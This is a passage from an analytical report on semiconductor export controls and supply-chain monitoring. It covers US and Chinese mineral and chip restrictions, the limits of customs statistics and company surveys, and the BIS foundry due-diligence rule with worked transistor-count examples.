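The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, so carmakers and chip buyers had little chance to tell BIS which of their suppliers it would affect. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it by two months just before then. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will return in January 2027.

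### China's controls on minerals

China has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China announced that it would in principle allow no dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States. Such a ban is hard to enforce once goods have reached a third country. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the following months, which suggests that China had the same trouble preventing diversion that the United States has with accelerators.

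China imposed its rare-earth controls in two stages. Since April 2025, exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. In October, China added five more elements and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes.

China's claim over foreign goods resembled the American *de minimis* test, but with a much lower threshold. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other rare-earth products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Products made with Chinese processing technology could also have fallen under the rules. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, advanced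 memory chips, or the machines that produce and test such chips. That would have given Beijing a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and ASML's other main customers.

China's provisions on foreign-made goods would also have given Beijing the same information problem as BIS. If a Japanese factory had made a magnet partly with Chinese dysprosium and sold it to a German pump maker, Chinese customs would not have seen the sale, and the ministry in Beijing would have had to rely on the factory to declare it. China suspended the provisions before they were due to take effect in December 2025, so nobody knows how well companies would have complied.

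The earlier licensing did affect trade. The German broadcaster DW reported that China's rare-earth exports fell by 31 per cent from August to September 2025, before the October rules existed. A single month's fall could be partly chance, but carmakers had already struggled to get magnets that spring. There is less evidence of harm to chipmakers.

In November 2026, China extended the pause on the October rules by two months, to 10 January. The Ministry of Commerce gave no further details (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) treats this and the matching American extension as parts of one truce. The table shows what the governments have suspended and what they have kept.

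| Measure | Announced | Suspended since | Suspended until | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch order on Nexperia | 30 September 2025 | 19 November 2025 | No date given; the order was for one year | The Amsterdam court's limits on Wingtech's control |
| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions on the listed firms themselves |
| China's October rare-earth rules | 9 October 2025 | November 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Licences for the seven elements controlled in April 2025 |
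| China's ban on gallium, germanium and related exports to the US | 3 December 2024 | November 2025 | 27 January 2027 | A ban on dual-use exports to American military users |

Based on the last entry, from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), American defence suppliers may still be unable to buy gallium that a phone maker can import.

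### Stopping a chain and keeping it running

In each of these cases, a government could cut off a supply within days on its own authority. Beijing could hold back packaged chips, and Washington could cut a company off from American goods. Nexperia's headquarters, under Dutch court supervision, could withhold wafers. None of them could replace the missing production stage. The Dutch order protected a factory in Hamburg but did not provide a way to package its wafers, and China's control of the Dongguan plant did not provide wafers for it to package.

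The Nexperia case also shows the limits of this argument. Within a year both halves of the company had replaced much of what they lost, because transistors and diodes are simple products and other firms already had suitable factories. Some rival power-chip makers seem to have taken part of Nexperia China's business. For chips like these, probably no country can keep the chain running alone for the first several months. For AI accelerators the period would be much longer, since China still has no substitute for ASML's EUV machines.

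### When acting alone has worked

China's use of its controls in 2025 is good evidence that a government acting alone can get what it wants. In late May 2025, Washington told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after a deal in which China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. In the autumn, Beijing got the affiliates rule and the Dutch order suspended within about seven weeks. But it did not get Nexperia back for Wingtech, because the Amsterdam court was not a party to the bargain and kept its own measures in place.

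The Dutch government can also claim some success, since it wanted to keep Nexperia's production and expertise in Europe, and the European business is still operating and growing. Most members of parliament accepted Karremans's explanation, though some thought he might have handled the matter differently. The court has not yet established what Zhang would have done without the order, so it is unclear how much the order achieved. The court did find reasonable grounds to doubt that Nexperia had been run properly, and it ordered an investigation (CMS). In a letter, the Dutch government claimed that Nexperia was the last company able to make such older chips in Europe, but this is too strong, since Infineon also has fabs there.

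American controls have had the most dramatic effects on single companies. In April 2018, BIS barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The United States wanted something specific that ZTE could deliver, and ZTE had no other source for the parts.

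The Huawei case is closer to today's disputes. In May 2020, the US government extended the foreign direct product rule so that TSMC could no longer make Huawei's own chips without an American licence. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. The rule cut Huawei off from the world's best foundry, at least for chips that Huawei ordered in its own name.

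Three years later, in August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. SMIC had used foreign DUV machines, which it could buy because the American rule on Huawei's chips did not stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling equipment to Chinese foundries. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC on its own, but it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to help slow the development of a substitute. Their controls on the machines took effect only that summer and autumn.

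## What trade statistics and company surveys show

The cheapest way to monitor the chip supply chain is to use records that governments already have. Importers and exporters must declare the type, value, and origin or destination of their goods to customs. Statistical offices add up these declarations and publish the totals, usually every month. The totals leave out company names and use product codes that governments drew up mainly to collect duties.

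### Customs codes

Nearly all countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add its own digits after them. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) lists 72 six-digit codes related to chips. Of these, 16 cover materials, 29 cover equipment, and 27 cover chips and related parts such as resistors and circuit boards. Trade under the 72 codes came to about $1.2 trillion in 2022.

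| Code | Goods | What an analyst can't tell from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 3818.00 | Silicon wafers before any circuits are printed on them | Size and quality |
| 3707.90 | Photographic chemicals, including photoresist | Whether a resist is for EUV, or for chips at all |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips | Whether a machine prints, etches or deposits films |
| 8541 | Diodes, transistors, LEDs and solar cells | Six-digit codes separate most of these, but not by model or quality |
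| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Whether a chip runs an AI model or a washing machine |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | Whether the memory is the high-bandwidth kind |
| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits | Almost everything about them |
| 8471.50, 8471.80, 8473.30 | Computer processing units, other computer units, and computer parts | Whether there is an AI accelerator inside |

One of these categories, "other" integrated circuits, was the world's seventh most traded product in 2023, with $321 billion of trade, according to OEC's *Electronic integrated circuits*. Longer national codes help only a little. The EU's version of the system has more than 10,000 codes, but Bonnet, Ciani and colleagues (2025) found in *EU's strengths and weaknesses in the global semiconductor sector* that these codes still cannot separate the most advanced logic chips from ordinary ones.

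Customs data also do not identify the final user, and they exclude software and design services because these are not goods. Hillrichs and Wölfl left chip design out of their trade analysis because they lacked detailed figures.

Trade statistics also omit chips that are already built into other products. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, estimates that the United States uses about $156 billion worth of chips a year, makes about $68 billion worth and imports only $40 billion worth. He concludes that around $50 billion worth arrive inside phones, cars and other products. The true figure is probably higher, because his calculation does not subtract American exports. Many of the imported chips are American chips returning after packaging abroad, which is why Malaysia, which has few fabs, was the second-largest source of American chip imports in 2024.

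Governments can write more precise codes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) describes tariff lines, added by the United States in January 2026, that sort some AI chips by performance and use. The 25 per cent tariff applies to chips in two narrow bands. One band covers chips with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" between 14,000 and 17,500. The second measure, taken from American export rules, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator two generations older than the Rubin, falls in this band. Each exempt use, such as large data centres, research or startups, has its own line.

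The Rubin's memory is far too fast for either band, so under the January guidance importers could enter it on the line for goods that don't meet the thresholds, alongside ordinary computer parts, without stating a use. Customs would learn a good deal about the H200 from the new lines but almost nothing about its successors.

### Comparing two countries' records

Two customs services usually record the same shipment, one when it leaves and one when it arrives. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Exporters generally report the value of goods as loaded for departure, while importers generally add freight and insurance, so the analyst has to remove those costs first:

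Gap = M ÷ (1 + f) − X

Here M is the value of imports the buying country reports, X is the value of exports the selling country reports, and f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the export value. A positive gap means that the buying country recorded more goods arriving than the selling country recorded leaving.

Japan and Malaysia provide an example. In 2024 Japan reported exporting $1,807 million worth of chips to Malaysia, while Malaysia reported importing $2,810 million worth from Japan, according to UN figures that Miller reproduces. Chips are light and valuable, so suppose that freight and insurance add 2 per cent:

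2,810 ÷ 1.02 − 1,807 = 948

The gap is about $948 million, or 52 per cent of the exports Japan reported. The assumption about freight makes little difference. If freight and insurance cost 10 per cent of the chips' value, the gap would still be $748 million, and they would have to cost 55 per cent to close it.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

The most likely explanation is that many Japanese chips reach Malaysia through a third economy. Suppose a Japanese chipmaker sells $10 million of chips to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a factory in Penang for $11 million. If the chipmaker doesn't know where the chips will end up, Japan records an export to Singapore. Malaysia records an import from Japan, because importers normally declare where goods were made. A comparison of the two countries' records then shows $11 million of Malaysian imports from Japan and no matching Japanese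 exports, even though nobody misreported anything.

Hong Kong makes hardly any chips, but it imported $203 billion worth in 2023 and exported $194 billion worth. Singapore imported $88 billion worth and exported $104 billion worth, although some of those exports came from its own factories. Miller puts reported chip exports worldwide at around $800 billion that year, while the industry's total sales were about $527 billion. Much of the difference arises because trade statistics count the same chip each time it crosses a border.

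Classification causes further gaps. *SIA's Semiconductors and the Future of the HS (2019)*, from the American Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that customs services apply the definitions differently, so the same chip can have different codes in different markets. The codes also change. UNCTAD's *Trade in ICT goods statistics* describes how the 2022 edition of the HS split some electronics codes and deleted others. When two countries adopt an edition in different years, their codes will not match until both have adopted it. Analysts also choose which products to count. SIA (2025) removes solar cells from its chip figures, for example, and an analyst who did not would count solar panels as chips.

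Smaller gaps can arise when goods leave in December and arrive in January, the two countries convert currencies at different rates, or a company values a shipment between its own subsidiaries differently at each end. In a map of the chip trade reprinted in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Reinsch, Benson and Arasasingham, 2022), Boston Consulting Group warns of "significant disparities" between countries' figures and uses the importer's figure where possible.

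An investigator looking for diversion should therefore start with the direction of the gap. If a smuggler declared accelerators for Malaysia but sent them to China, the exporting country would record goods that never reached Malaysia, which would make the gap negative. The gap between Japan and Malaysia is positive. If the accelerators did enter Malaysia and a smuggler later took them to China as "computer parts", the exporting country's records would match Malaysia's import records.

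The ordinary errors are also large compared with what an investigator wants to find. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, $948 million would buy about 23,700 accelerators. A sudden change in a gap that has been stable for years is better evidence than the size of the gap. A narrow product with few sellers is also easier to follow than a broad category. This is why the rise in American antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico after China's ban was so noticeable.

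### The American survey of 2021

Trade statistics cannot show how many chips a carmaker has in its warehouse, so governments have sometimes asked companies directly. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department sent questions to American and foreign chip designers, manufacturers, distributors, suppliers of materials and machines, and companies that buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) set a reply period of 24 September to 8 November.

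The questions required chipmakers to give their sales by type of chip and expected use, their stocks, and the time each production step took. For the products with the longest order backlogs, they also had to name the top three customers and each one's share of sales. Buyers had to identify the chips they found hardest to get and say how much production they had delayed. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also supplied a public version.

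The question about customers met the most resistance. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to RPN Radio's *Top global chipmakers resist US bid for supply-chain data*. South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. Taiwan's government reportedly opposed the request too (Lee, *Taiwan TSMC Opposes US Semiconductor Data Request*). Verdict reported that industry watchers in China argued the request would put Chinese firms at a disadvantage.

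These objections had some basis. A foundry's order book shows which products its customers are planning, and TSMC's customers compete with one another. BIS also runs American export controls, so a company that named a Chinese customer to help with a shortage would be informing the office that could later restrict sales to that customer. BIS promised not to publish confidential answers, but that promise did not rule out other uses of them within the government.

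The request was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies did not respond, the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported that only 23 submissions were listed on the day of the deadline. More than 150 companies eventually replied, including nearly all the major chipmakers. But TSMC gave no detailed information about its customers, NDTV reported, and Samsung and SK hynix planned to leave out details to protect trade secrets (Lee and Yang, 2021, *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*). Raimondo later said that a few answers were inadequate and that her department would follow up with those companies individually (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

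The survey still produced useful information that customs codes could not have provided. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) traced the shortage mainly to a lack of fab capacity and identified the kinds of chips in shortest supply and the manufacturing processes involved. These were mostly older chips, such as the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices.

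The most widely quoted result was that buyers' median stocks fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. That figure covers only the chips that buyers found hardest to get, and it comes from just 25 companies, as Knight pointed out in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. It was also four months old when the department published it in January 2022, and in four months a factory with five days' stock would have used up and replaced that stock about 24 times.

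The department announced that the data confirmed Congress urgently needed to pass its chip subsidies. Leopold (2022), in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, replied that the data mostly confirmed that supply chains were disrupted. He had a point, since a shortage of fab capacity does not in itself show that the new fabs should be American. Companies asked to join a multilateral survey might reasonably wonder what policy their answers would be used to support.

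### The survey of older chips

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began another survey to find out how much American industry depended on older kinds of chips from Chinese-owned foundries. It used its powers under the Defense Production Act, so companies had to answer. The bureau's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 companies that use chips, with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue, and 22 that supply them. The users' products contained an estimated $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world sales.

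Even though the survey was compulsory, the main problem was that many companies didn't know the answer. About 44 per cent of the users could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, while 38 per cent said their products did and 17 per cent said they did not. Companies could name the foundry for only 23 per cent of the defence industry products known or expected to contain such chips.

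BIS estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 2.8 per cent of the chips in the users' products, or 1.3 per cent by value. Three large companies accounted for 80 per cent of those chips, so a mistake by one of them could change the estimate considerably. But companies that were confident about their supply chains reported similar shares to companies that were not, which makes a large undercount less likely.

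The survey also found that a small share of chips can be spread across many products. The average car in the survey contained more than 1,700 chips, so most cars would have at least one from a Chinese-owned foundry even if such foundries made under 3 per cent of the chips.

### Why companies know only their direct suppliers

A company that buys a finished circuit board usually does not learn from the supplier which foundries made the chips on it. The supplier may treat this information as a trade secret, or may not have it because it bought the chips from a distributor. The brand name on a chip often identifies only the designer, who may use several foundries. Taking the product apart may not help either, because chips often carry no visible sign of where they were made.

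Few companies have had a commercial reason to find out where all their chips come from. Tracing every chip in a car would mean questioning suppliers several layers down, and the answers would change whenever one of them switched to a cheaper part. The German carmakers that struggled to judge the Nexperia shortage in 2025 faced this difficulty. A survey of foundries is therefore likely to produce better information about where chips come from than a survey of carmakers, though foundries may know little about where the chips go.

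### What OECD and industry data add

Industry figures are more detailed than customs figures in some respects. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry survey of chip sales, distinguishes about 75 types of chip and shows which industries buy them. Bonnet and colleagues used it to find that 37 per cent of the chips shipped to Europe go to the car industry. But its "Europe" includes the Middle East and Africa, and its regional figures don't show which countries the chips went to.

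The trade association SEMI publishes forecasts of fab capacity. SIA (2025) used industry data of this kind to estimate that world capacity for older chips grew from 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023. China accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase, as its capacity grew from 1.2 million to 3 million. Unlike trade statistics, capacity figures include production that never crosses a border. However, they measure what fabs could make, and a fab may run well below its capacity.

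Governments can combine their chip figures only if they define chips in the same way. If one country counted image sensors as logic chips and another did not, their logic totals would not be comparable. The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* (2024) proposes common definitions that divide chips into logic, memory, analogue and other types, and classify fabs by their technology, capacity and the chips they can make. The OECD's database of fab capacity builds on this work. *Speaking the same chip language* (Samek and Silva, 2024) presents the shared definitions as a basis for cooperation between governments. Definitions are probably among the easiest things for rival governments to agree on, because adopting them does not require anyone to share data.

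### Which purposes the records can serve

Existing records are most useful for early warning of shortages. The European Commission's research service runs a tool that checks 127 customs codes for signs of dependence. For each product, it tests whether one country supplies more than half of the EU's imports, whether imports are concentrated overall, whether they exceed exports, and whether they make up more than 60 per cent of the EU's supply. A product counts as at risk if it meets at least one of the first two conditions and at least one of the last two.

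The tool has identified some real vulnerabilities. Using 2022 data, it flagged gallium and germanium products that China began to restrict in August 2023. It also flagged diodes and small transistors, the kinds of chips Nexperia makes, in results that Bonnet and colleagues published months before the Dutch government intervened at the company. But customs codes don't show where a company packages its chips or how much stock its customers hold. A short, regular survey could collect this information without asking for customers' names.

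Published statistics can at best suggest where to look for diversion. The customs declarations behind them are much more useful because they name the buyer and seller. Bonnet and colleagues want access to individual companies' declarations. For their study, France provided import data on its chip companies, but only as totals for each product, without identifying the companies. If an EU member shares so little with the EU's own researchers, Malaysia and China are unlikely to share their declarations with the US government without strong guarantees.

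Verifying an agreement on AI would require a nearly complete count of accelerators, which trade statistics and company surveys cannot provide. Trade statistics could help inspectors estimate how many chipmaking machines a country has imported, since the machines are expensive and few companies sell them. But when SMIC makes an accelerator for Huawei and a Chinese data centre installs it, the chip never crosses a border, and no foreign government can require SMIC or Huawei to answer a survey.

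## Reports required from foundries and packaging companies

Since 2025 the United States has required foundries abroad to report directly to BIS on some of the advanced chips they make. This regulation, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, is probably the most developed working example of cross-border production reporting. Each report gives the chip's designer, the product and the quantity, none of which appears in published trade statistics. BIS wrote the rule after it emerged that TSMC had unknowingly made processor dies for Huawei.

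### How TSMC came to supply Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a processor die made by TSMC. Huawei had been cut off from TSMC since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

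Nobody has published an exact count of the dies. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei had used an intermediary to order "potentially millions" of chips. CSIS reported in March 2025 that government officials put the number at more than 2 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million accelerators.

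TSMC did not know what Sophgo would do with the dies, and the deception came to light only because somebody opened a finished product.

BIS's earlier guidance to foundries was also too lax. It told them to be suspicious of an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits in its export controls. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine several into a more powerful product. A foundry could not necessarily rely on the customer's design files instead, because contracts may forbid it to analyse them and because a chip's performance is hard to judge from them.

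BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that manufacturers can establish for themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the foundry and the packaging company can together estimate how many transistors the finished product contains. BIS published the rule in January 2025, the same month it added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. Foundries had to comply from 31 January.

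### Working through the rule

The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything finer, and to any logic chip with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. This covers far more than AI accelerators, since the main processor in an ordinary phone also qualifies. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip goes through these steps:

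1. Presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says about it.
2. Check whether BIS has approved the designer. If it has, the presumption falls away, and the manufacturer can rely on the designer's own figures for the chip's performance.
3. If not, check whether the designer counts as "authorised". An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and has agreed to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. This also removes the presumption.
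4. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, count the transistors in the finished package. The presumption falls away if the count is low enough and a trusted company confirms it. That company can be the foundry, if it does the packaging itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, or a packaging company on a BIS list.
5. If none of these checks succeeds, treat the chip as restricted and obtain a licence wherever a restricted chip would need one.

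The Rubin is still controlled after the presumption is removed. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC can accept Nvidia's own classification of the chip, which will still be "restricted" because the Rubin is plainly a data-centre chip. BIS aimed the rule at customers whose statements it does not trust.

BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. The list of packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Malaysia's KESM Industries. Two other Malaysian packaging companies, Inari and Unisem, were not on it.

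BIS uses an estimate of the transistors in each die, so that nobody has to inspect the design:

transistor count of a die = transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres

The manufacturer then adds up the counts for the dies in the package. The total must be below 30 billion. For a package without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, which may be an oversight.

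### One chip as an example

Suppose a startup in Penang, Malaysia, designs a chip for network equipment (the company and its figures are invented). TSMC makes the chip with a process that fits 90 million transistors in a square millimetre, and the die measures 300 square millimetres:

90 million × 300 = 27 billion

In October 2026 the startup is not on BIS's list of approved designers, and it cannot be authorised because Malaysia is not a qualifying country. But the chip has 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit. If TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan, it can confirm the count itself and ship the chip without treating it as restricted. If ASE does the packaging, ASE can confirm the count. If the startup chooses a packaging company that BIS has not approved, nobody can give a confirmation that BIS will accept, and the chip is still presumed to be restricted.

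If the startup asks ASE to put two of these dies in one package, the total is 54 billion transistors, and the chip is presumed to be restricted even though each die would have passed on its own. Counting transistors across the whole package catches customers who order small dies and combine them later to evade the restriction, provided that the packaging company counts honestly.

A slightly larger die of 360 square millimetres would have 32.4 billion transistors. It would fail in 2026, but in 2027 it would pass if the package contained no high-bandwidth memory.

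The estimated transistor count is crude because it depends on how many transistors the process could fit in the die's area, not how many the designer used. A die with a lot of empty space gets the same count as a full die of the same area. This is unfair to some designers, but it makes the rule harder to cheat, since a foundry can measure a die's area without understanding what the circuit does.

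### What foundries report

Foundries send BIS a report every quarter on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips that they made for authorised designers. It must include:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the name of each product, and its model number if the foundry knows it
- the number of chips sold to the designer during the quarter
- a completed form on the checks that the foundry made on the customer.

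The first reports were due on 31 May 2025, and later ones are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

The form includes questions meant to detect front companies, such as whether the customer lacks a website, whether its telephone number belongs to a different country from its address, and whether its senior managers also work for a company on an American restricted list. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a warning sign, which the foundry must investigate before going ahead. These questions should expose a hastily created front company, but they would be less effective against an established designer with real products, which is what Sophgo appeared to be.

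The reports leave out approved designers, so TSMC does not have to include the accelerators it makes for Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. As a result, the reports omit most of the AI accelerators made outside China. BIS says it wants to know more about companies it has not vetted, and that it also checks licences and trade data for signs of problems with those it has vetted. This is a sensible way to look for diversion but of little use for counting the world's AI chips. The same form would work for counting them if BIS extended it to all designers.

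The rule's most novel feature is that it covers transfers within a country, which customs services do not record. If Samsung makes AI chips for an authorised Korean designer and delivers them in South Korea, it has to tell the US government how many it sold.

### Eighteen months of doubt

It soon became unclear how much of the rule still applied. The rule specifies which chips a foundry must presume to be restricted, but a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world. BIS issued both rules in the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it needed no licence to send a die to a designer in Malaysia, even if it had to presume the die was restricted.

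John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, complained to BIS about this in August 2026. His letter, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, said the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without making the checks. The article says the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule. Alper, reporting for Reuters, says the administration had declined to enforce a different rule, which the foundry rule refers to, and the text of the two regulations supports her. Moolenaar also asked BIS to create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies, according to the Select Committee (2026).

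Others in Congress had raised similar concerns that summer. In June two senators, one from each party, asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). They wrote that export controls "offer no meaningful protection to American national security" if a buyer could get around them by placing an order with a foundry (quoted in Nellis, 2026).

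### The change of November 2026

BIS responded with the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, which also brought in the new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the changes for foundries are meant to give the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

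The main change is that transistor counts no longer help designers in some countries. 이 (2026) explains in the Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that the restriction applies if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or another country on three American lists of countries of concern. It also applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry in pieces small enough to avoid the restriction.

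| Designer | Until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Presumption removed; no quarterly report | No change |
| Authorised, for example in Taiwan or South Korea | Presumption removed; foundry reports every quarter | No change, but the status is due to become temporary after 31 December 2026 |
| Neither, but in a country without special restrictions | A low transistor count removes the presumption | No change |
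| Neither, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | A low transistor count removes the presumption | The designer must get BIS approval, or the manufacturer needs a licence |
| Chinese, or with a Chinese parent company | A low transistor count removes the presumption | The manufacturer needs a licence |

The invented Penang startup's chip with 27 billion transistors is now presumed to be restricted, as is anything else the startup designs for a modern process, even a chip with 2 billion transistors that nobody would use to train an AI model. The startup can apply for approval, but BIS describes its list as one for designers that plan to make restricted AI chips, and the startup has no such plans. When BIS and other agencies judge an application, they also consider the export controls of the applicant's home country, in this case Malaysia.

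The change will probably make evasion harder, since a small front company in Singapore or Malaysia can no longer rely on a transistor count. But its organisers could move to a country that is not on any of the lists and hide who owns the company. BIS can add countries to the lists, though presumably only after somebody notices the problem. Foundries also have to investigate indirect Chinese ownership, which is as hard here as under the suspended affiliates rule.

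BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, and with it the worldwide licence requirement. This may have weakened the reporting. A Korean designer agrees to be reported on so that its foundry does not have to treat the chips as restricted. If restricted chips can go to customers in South Korea or Europe without a licence anyway, the designer gains much less from agreeing.

### The industry's objections

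BIS presented the original rule as a response to companies' requests for clearer guidance. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members include nearly all American chip companies by revenue and about two-thirds of foreign ones, replied with a list of practical complaints.

The association mainly asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. If BIS was worried about small chips being joined together, the exemption could exclude those with high-bandwidth memory or similar connections. This seems reasonable, and it matters more now that a designer in Malaysia or Singapore cannot use a transistor count.

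The association also wanted exemptions for prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer receives a few hundred dies. The association suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer for each production run. That is too few to build a large AI system, but because the limit would apply to each run, a customer that joined one every month could collect 7,200 dies in a year.

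Another objection is that when an unapproved designer uses an outside packaging company, that company must confirm the transistor count before the foundry can ship the wafers. The packaging company has not yet received them, so it can only describe the package it plans to make. The association is right that this does not check the finished product. BIS could fix this by requiring a second confirmation after packaging, though the association asked it to drop the first one when the packaging company is already approved.

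The association also argued that only the packaging company can confirm how many transistors a package contains, and that firms that only test chips should not be eligible for the list. This would affect KESM, the only Malaysian company on the list, because its main business is testing.

The association's request that BIS exclude "dummy" transistors from the count is less convincing. Designers add these non-working transistors to keep a chip's surface even during manufacturing. BIS's formula uses only the area of the die and the density of the process, so nobody counts individual transistors. To subtract the dummies, a foundry would have to study the design, which BIS was trying to avoid.

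BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year, and to 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in all. That is less than 14 minutes each, which might be enough to fill in a form but is hardly enough to find out who owns a designer in another country.

The reports also contain the kind of customer data that TSMC refused to give the Commerce Department in 2021. Under the foundry rule, TSMC has to name authorised designers and report how many chips each one bought. Unlike in 2021, these designers have agreed to this disclosure in return for easier shipping, and the largest customers, whose plans would interest competitors most, are exempt. BIS respects foundries' contracts insofar as it does not ask them to open design files.

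BIS has so far given the industry more time but little else. Authorised status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December to give designers more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. A designer that applies on the last day can remain authorised for another 180 days, until the end of June 2027. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers. The extension did not take up the association's other requests.

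Companies can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS will receive the comments, but its officials may not make the final decisions on them, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

### Who receives the information

The rule makes chip production more transparent only to the US government. TSMC reports to Washington on chips it makes in Taiwan, and Samsung on chips it makes in South Korea. A Malaysian packaging company may have to vouch to a foundry for a package's contents so that the foundry can satisfy American officials. The rule does not require anyone to send copies to the governments of Taiwan, South Korea or Malaysia.

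The November rule warns that the United States may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new American restrictions because they lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington to "give us a list", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

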